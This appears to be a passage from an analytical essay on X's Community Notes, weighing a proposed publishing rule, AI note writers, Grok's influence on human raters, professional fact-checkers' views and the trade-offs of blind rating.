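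The standard could still drift if X kept adding notes that its ordinary formula had approved. If Grok's answers made raters in both camps more lenient, some of those notes would be weak, and each weak note could serve as a precedent.

More publications would also affect the other links by giving the models that choose posts and write notes more examples of success, and by raising AI writers' quotas. If a writer's hit rate rose by the same 39.2%, from 10% to 13.9%, its quota would eventually rise from 50 notes a day to 167. Many of the ratings the rule had saved could then go to the extra notes.

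The new rule makes published notes harder to suppress, but it also makes it easier to push a note through. In Laprevotte's simulations, a single established account could suppress 5.6% of the published notes it targeted, compared with 24.4% under X's main formula alone. But five established accounts voting together could get 17.7% of pending notes published, up from 4.0%. Five raters who had all believed the same wrong answer from Grok could have a similar effect without coordinating. A stricter version of the rule lowers the 17.7% to 11.9%, but it adds only 19,927 notes and saves only about ten minutes on the typical note.

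Of the extra notes the rule added before their status locked, 34.1% no longer passed once all the ratings were in. If X kept rechecking the notes until then, 22,351 additions would remain, with a Helpful share of 91.0%, about the same as for X's own publications. A replay can't show how people would have reacted to the extra notes, but a live trial could test this by publishing a random half of the qualifying notes and comparing the later ratings of both halves.

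Li and colleagues suggest reusing past verdicts more directly, by attaching an approved note to new posts that make the same claim. This would save more ratings, since nobody would have to judge the note from scratch. It would also spread any mistake in the original note, whereas Laprevotte's rule still requires people to rate each text.

### What professional fact-checkers recommend

Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts interviewed 29 professional fact-checkers from organizations operating in 41 countries for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026). One called community-based verification "a good idea that has been badly implemented." The interviewees valued its reach and sometimes used notes as leads, but thought it was too slow and worked poorly on contentious subjects.

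Many were open to AI note writers, which they thought could draft notes, find existing fact-checks and combine several contributors' work. They also worried about invented sources, bias and errors that sound convincing. One pointed out that companies develop these systems in one part of the world and deploy them everywhere, so the AI may misread local disputes. Many wanted people to supervise anything an AI wrote.

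The interviews took place between May and September 2025, and X admitted its first AI note writer on September 2. Most participants were therefore judging a plan, not the program that now writes half of the published notes. They also had a professional interest in the answer, because Meta had just announced that it would replace fact-checkers with volunteers in the United States.

Bozkurt and colleagues developed a three-tier model from these views. AI sorts the flagged posts, volunteers handle simple claims with AI's help, and professionals investigate claims that are complex or could cause serious harm. Volunteers can pass difficult cases to the professionals.

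This would bring outside evidence into the loop, but it would also let an AI decide which claims get expert attention. The line between claims that need expertise and claims that don't is unclear. Participants said that checking whether an old image is being presented as new needs no expertise, yet the false note about the Boston footage was about exactly that. Professionals would therefore need to check a random sample of the posts the AI sent to volunteers.

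Fact-checkers aren't necessarily independent of AI either. The study included only those who used generative AI at work. AI note writers often cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact, according to the R Street Institute. If a fact-checker relied on Grok and an AI note then cited the fact-check, the note would repeat an AI's claim with the added authority of a fact-check. Auditors would have to record how they used AI and base their verdicts on evidence they had examined themselves.

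### Where safeguards conflict

Labeling text as AI-written can interfere with independent voting. Such labels increased deference in the face experiment and divided people by party in Renault and colleagues' survey. X shows its label on the rating form. Showing it only after the vote would protect the rating from the label's influence, and readers would still see it on the published note. However, contributors who want to examine AI notes more carefully would no longer know which notes those are before voting.

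Using AI to help raters creates a similar problem. Li and colleagues propose having one AI argue against a note while another defends it, so that raters can spot misused sources without doing all the research. That could improve votes on difficult claims, where people tend to leave good notes unrated. But raters would also read AI arguments just before they vote, which blind rating is meant to prevent. If both AIs had the same gap in their knowledge, neither would point it out.

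The most direct drawback of blind rating is that it delays notes. A note that receives two ratings an hour reaches ten ratings in five hours. If half of its raters have already read Grok's reply and X counts only the others, it takes ten hours. Laprevotte cites research showing that notes have typically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement has already occurred, so the extra five hours could remove much of their remaining value.

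X could avoid the delay by counting all votes when it first decides whether to show a note, and only blind votes when it sets the note's final status two weeks later. Readers would get corrections as quickly as they do now, and the AI could train on the cleaner final status. But a false note that Grok had helped to publish would stay up until enough blind votes came in, and the blind voters might already have seen it under the post.
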